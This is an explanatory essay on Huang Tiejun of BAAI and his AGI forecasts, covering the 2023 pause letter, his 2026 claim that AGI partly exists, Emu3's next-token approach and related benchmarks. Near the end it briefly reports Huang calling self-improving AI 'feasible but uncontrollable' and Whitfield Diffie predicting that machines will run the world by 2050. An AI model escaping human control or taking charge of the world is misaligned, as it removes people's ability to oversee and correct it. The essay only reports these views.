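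Trial and error is easier to predict than inspiration, because more money and computers usually allow more trials, but nobody can plan when an inspiration will come. Huang's forecasts had relied on steady technological progress, so they are most reliable if the remaining work is mostly engineering. If AGI still needs several original ideas, a figure like twenty years is closer to a guess. The summary doesn't record which of these he thought was the case.

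In another interview in mid-2025, Huang made the stranger claim that the pause letter was why OpenAI had still not released GPT-5, more than two years after GPT-4.

There is a little evidence for this. In April 2023, a few weeks after the letter appeared, Altman said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not be for some time. But he also criticised the letter, and he did not say that it had changed the company's plans.

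Logogram rightly calls Huang's claim implausible. OpenAI had released several major models in the meantime, including o1, which appeared in September 2024 and began the line of "reasoning" models that work through a problem at length before they answer. Logogram also points to many signs that OpenAI delayed using the name GPT-5 because it feared that a modest improvement would disappoint people. The timing doesn't fit Huang's claim either, since a six-month pause would have ended in September 2023 and GPT-5 came out in August 2025. By then OpenAI had also released GPT-4.5, which it described as its largest model so far, so it had plainly not stopped at GPT-4.

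The mistake matters because Huang's explanation would lead him to overestimate how quickly the large-model route was advancing on its own. If OpenAI could have built a much stronger model in 2023 and chose not to, as Huang thought, the technology was moving faster than the public could see. But if OpenAI was waiting for a model good enough to deserve the name, making models larger was bringing smaller gains than it had hoped, and it needed new methods such as the one behind o1. Huang doesn't seem to have concluded that progress was faster than it looked, at least in the remarks that Logogram reports.

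In the same interview he argued against slowing down. Asked whether advancing AI and making it safe were contradictory goals, Huang replied that one shouldn't blunt a spear for fear that it is too sharp, but should build stronger shields. He was playing on the Chinese word for contradiction, 矛盾, which literally means "spear-shield" and comes from an old story about a merchant who claims his spear can pierce any shield and his shield can stop any spear.

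Huang didn't withdraw his support for the 2023 letter, although the two positions are hard to reconcile. Logogram observes that a six-month pause may not blunt the spear but does interrupt its sharpening. The positions could be consistent if he wanted the pause as time to work on shields. He has also called for people to put as much into responding to risks as they put into pursuing development, though he doubted that this would happen.

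Logogram finds that Huang's own institute, BAAI, has not produced much research on AI safety and security. It names the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute led by Zhou Bowen, as one of the most active Chinese organisations in the field.

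## Why did he say in 2026 that AGI already exists to some extent?

In early 2026, Huang told The Intellectual that AGI "has already been realized to a certain extent." The interview, which Geopolitechs translated, took place after *Nature* published a paper on BAAI's Emu3 model that February. In 2024 he had thought that machines able to do anything people can were twenty years away. The two statements are compatible because he was using a lower standard in 2026.

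### Two definitions, two answers

The lower standard for AGI is a system that can perform a wide variety of tasks, as people do. Huang thinks large models already meet it. He said that anyone can test them and that they are more capable than many people, so it is "somewhat unreasonable" to insist they aren't general. If AGI also requires self-awareness, he thinks nobody has built it yet, "or at least it remains an open question."

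The words "to a certain extent" make the claim easy to defend, because generality comes in degrees and a model that can write essays and debug programs plainly has some. Huang didn't say how much generality would be enough for AGI, or name a task on which failure would have been evidence against his claim.

He also said that large models had reached the level of the Turing test, which he described as the earliest standard for general intelligence. A 2025 study by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, provides good evidence that they had. Judges chatted for five minutes with a person and a program at the same time. They took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time when it was told to act as a particular kind of person, and 36% of the time when it wasn't. But a model can pass by sounding convincing for five minutes, so passing is little evidence of the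 range of work it can do.

Huang's history of the stricter definition is doubtful. He said that the term AGI appeared in the late 1990s and originally assumed self-awareness. But the physicist Mark Gubrud, who seems to have used the term first, in 1997, wrote that such systems did not have to be "conscious". He had in mind machines that could replace human brains in jobs such as running a factory or flying an aeroplane. In 2017 Huang himself used the definition he now calls "overly strict", which includes self-awareness.

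### Why 2018, and why prediction?

Huang dates the decisive breakthrough to 2018, when OpenAI trained its first GPT model. Until then, he says, people designed intelligence by hand. For an expert system, for instance, programmers might write thousands of rules such as "if the patient has a fever and a stiff neck, consider meningitis". GPT learned by predicting the next token in about 7,000 books. With a little further training, it could answer questions about a passage or judge whether one sentence followed from another. Huang compares this to evolution, which produced intelligent animals without a designer.

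The break was less sharp than that, since neural networks had been learning to recognise pictures from data for years, and in 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero became stronger at Go than any person by playing against itself. Huang gave a more gradual account on stage in June 2026, saying that next-token prediction was an old idea and that large models drew on decades of work, as 贾 reports. GPT was new because training on one simple exercise helped it with many different tasks, so 2018 is a reasonable date for the start of *general* ability.

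Huang also chose this date in hindsight. In 2019, a year after GPT was released, he and two colleagues were still arguing that stronger intelligence needed more realistic neurons.

He thinks next-token prediction works because prediction is the core of intelligence. An animal uses past experience to decide whether to flee, and people read books to judge the future better. In his view, biological intelligence evolved by raising the odds of a correct choice, and training does something similar each time it corrects a model's guess.

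Next-token prediction may well be on the path to AGI, but intelligence involves more than prediction. A chess player has to predict the opponent's reply and also find a move that wins. Much of recent models' skill comes from a second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards the model for reaching a correct answer, whether or not its steps resemble anything a person wrote. DeepSeek, the first Chinese large-model team to publish in *Nature*, took a model that had learned by next-token prediction and trained it further with rewards alone. The model's score on an American school mathematics competition rose from about 16% to more than 70%.

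### What Emu3 adds

Huang believes that next-token prediction can handle any kind of data. His main evidence is Emu3, which BAAI developed and described in a paper, *Emu3*, in 2024.

Pictures don't come in words, so BAAI first trained a tokenizer, a separate program that turns them into something similar. It replaces each block of 8 by 8 pixels, roughly speaking, with a token, which is one of 32,768 visual "words". A picture of 512 by 512 pixels becomes 64 × 64 = 4,096 tokens. Four video frames of that size also become 4,096 tokens, because the tokenizer compresses time as well as space.

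A Transformer with 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) then learned to predict the next token, whether it stood for part of a word or part of a picture. BAAI trained it from scratch on text and images and added video later. Because pictures take up so many tokens, BAAI halved the penalty for mistakes on them to keep them from dominating the training. To draw a picture, the model produces visual tokens one after another from a description, and the tokenizer turns them into pixels. Most image generators of the time instead used diffusion, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step.

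BAAI compared Emu3 with several of these generators. GenEval, scored out of 1, checks whether a picture contains the right objects in the right number, colours and positions. DPG-Bench, scored out of 100, uses long, detailed descriptions.

| Model | Method | GenEval | DPG-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | Diffusion | 0.55 | 74.65 |
| DALL-E 3 | Diffusion | 0.67 | 83.50 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | Diffusion | 0.74 | not reported |
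| Emu3 | Next-token prediction | 0.66 | 80.60 |

Emu3 did nearly as well as DALL-E 3 and worse than Stable Diffusion 3. Its lead over SDXL on GenEval is doubtful, because another model first expanded the short descriptions for Emu3 and DALL-E 3. DeepSeek's 2025 report on its Janus-Pro model lists Emu3 at 0.54 on the same test, about level with SDXL. Emu3's lead on DPG-Bench is more convincing, since those descriptions are already long. BAAI also asked people to judge pictures made from 100 descriptions, and they rated Emu3 above SDXL and about equal to DALL-E 3.

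In other tests, Emu3 had a higher average score across twelve benchmarks than LLaVA-1.6, which answers questions about pictures. It also beat the video generator OpenSora 1.2. These are good results for a method that had struggled with pictures. But BAAI further trained the base model in one way to make pictures and in another to answer questions about them, so the scores don't all come from one finished model. Huang says the version modified for robots did as well as specialised systems on CALVIN, a test in which a simulated robot arm carries out a series of instructions at a desk.

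So the method works for text, pictures, short videos and some robot movements. Huang calls the larger claim, that it works for "any type of data", a belief that BAAI still has to test. One difficulty is that the tokenizer discards details, which the model then can't predict. Each visual token carries 15 bits, so a picture shrinks from about 786 kilobytes to under 8. Another difficulty is that Emu3 can process only 131,072 tokens at once, enough for 128 video frames of 512 by 512 pixels, or about five seconds of film. A robot cleaning a kitchen would need to keep track of much more.

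Emu3 also doesn't show that other methods would fail. Huang says diffusion can't capture the relationships between words, but in 2025 researchers at Renmin University and Ant Group released LLaDA, a language model that learns by filling in randomly hidden words, a form of diffusion adapted to text. It performed about as well as a Llama 3 model of the same size, which makes it hard to accept his claim that next-token prediction is the only universal path.

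### The Wright brothers return

The interviewer raised a common objection, that a model can't count as general intelligence until people can explain how it works internally. Huang called this a "bookish mindset" and answered with the example of the Wright brothers, which he had used in 2017 to defend copying the brain. The example suits large models better, because a Transformer keeps only a few features of a brain, just as the Wrights kept only a few features of a bird.

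He also criticised Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, for saying that DeepSeek's model showed no new scientific progress. Huang thought Hassabis was judging an invention by the standards of natural science. Scientists can study life because it already exists, he said, but someone has to build AI before anyone can study its laws. He said that if engineers waited for a full theory, they might not build it even in 300 years. In June he added that AI agents are black boxes, just as people are.

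This is a good reply to the objection as the interviewer put it. Nobody can fully explain how a brain produces a joke or a proof, yet nobody concludes that people lack general intelligence. But an explanation of how a model works would help predict where it will fail. People who watched the Wrights' aeroplane could see that it flew, but they could learn little from a short flight over a beach about how it would behave in a storm. If we call a system general, we expect it to cope with tasks that nobody has tried on it yet. Huang accepts part of this point. He told the interviewer that any finite measurement gives only a small window on intelligence, which fits awkwardly with his invitation to settle the matter by testing the models.

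He said of the belief that theory must come first, "I used to think that way myself, but eventually I liberated myself from it." Large language models did not change his mind, since he was already arguing for building first in his 2017 publications. If he ever believed that theory must come first, it was probably before then, perhaps when he worked mainly on image recognition and video coding, where engineers traditionally designed each step of a method themselves.

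His opinion of what to build did change. In 2017 he wanted a new kind of machine with a structure taken from biology. By 2026 he was defending a structure that engineers had designed and that ran on conventional computers, which he and his colleagues had considered poorly suited to neural networks. He didn't discuss that reversal in the interview. The simplest explanation is that large models worked and no brain-like machine had come close to them.

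The definition changed too. By his 2017 definition, his answer in 2026 would still have been "no" or "unclear".

### How strong was the evidence when he spoke?

Huang could have pointed to measurements of how much work AI models can do on their own. In March 2025 the evaluation group METR published *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, which estimates each model's "time horizon", the length of tasks it can complete with 50% success, measured by how long they take a skilled person. The longest time horizon was then about an hour and had been doubling about every seven months. At that pace, it would have reached about three hours by the time Huang spoke, roughly a year later.

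METR's tasks are largely software tasks, so a long time horizon is better evidence of skill in one kind of work than of general ability. Succeeding half the time is also a low standard for a job, since an employee who failed half their assignments would need close supervision.

Mathematics competitions are a different kind of test because their problems are new each year, so a model can't have memorised the answers. In July 2025 experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school pupils. Each scored 35 points out of 42, enough for a gold medal.

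That is well beyond being "stronger than many humans". If AGI means the ability to do a wide range of *intellectual* tasks, Huang's claim looks right, and even slightly understated. But neither result concerns physical work, such as clearing a table in an unfamiliar kitchen, which most people can do even if they couldn't prove a theorem.

### What is still missing

Huang agrees that the physical world is the weak point. He says that making models larger still improves them, and that only the supply of language data has reached its limit. Models have been trained on very little data about materials and forces. He gave the example of a robot running into a wall, and asked whether the wall is concrete, wood or glass. He wants to add scientific experiments and molecular measurements to the training data. He says that Emu3.5, the 2025 successor to Emu3, has begun to predict how things move and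 what causes what.

Huang argues that scaling will not reach an end because the world is infinitely complex and there will always be more to learn. But learning more may not stay affordable. Text was cheap to collect because people had already written it down, whereas nobody has recorded how a billion hands grip a cup. *Beyond Language Modeling*, a study presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, found that models need significantly more data for vision than for language.

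At BAAI's conference that June, Huang told reporters that world models were still at an early stage. According to 智东西, he expected wearable sensors and brain recordings to become the most important sources of data for world models and robots. In his closing lecture, he said a world model would eventually have to cover flowing water, fire and nuclear reactions.

Huang also made a stronger claim in the lecture than in the interview. According to 环球网, he said that Level 0 of his scale was over and that Level 1, at which machines exceed people in cognition, was happening now. He thought people at this stage could either "lie flat" (躺平, slang for giving up the struggle) or learn to trust the machines rationally.

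He gave no new date for AGI. He repeated 2035 as his date for superhuman ability in a physical body, but gave no dates for consciousness or self-awareness. He told reporters that AI had not developed consciousness in the narrow human sense but already behaved in ways that resembled it. He called self-improving AI "feasible but uncontrollable" (可行但不可控), though he didn't want to exaggerate the danger.

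In his opening talk at the same conference, the cryptographer Whitfield Diffie predicted that machine intelligence would surpass people and run the world by 2050, according to 智东西's *智源大会连甩1个大脑3个大模型4个智能体，图灵奖得主：2050机器智能将主宰世界* (2026). In Huang's timetable, machines have already surpassed people in cognition and will surpass them in physical ability in 2035, but he gives no year for machines taking charge.
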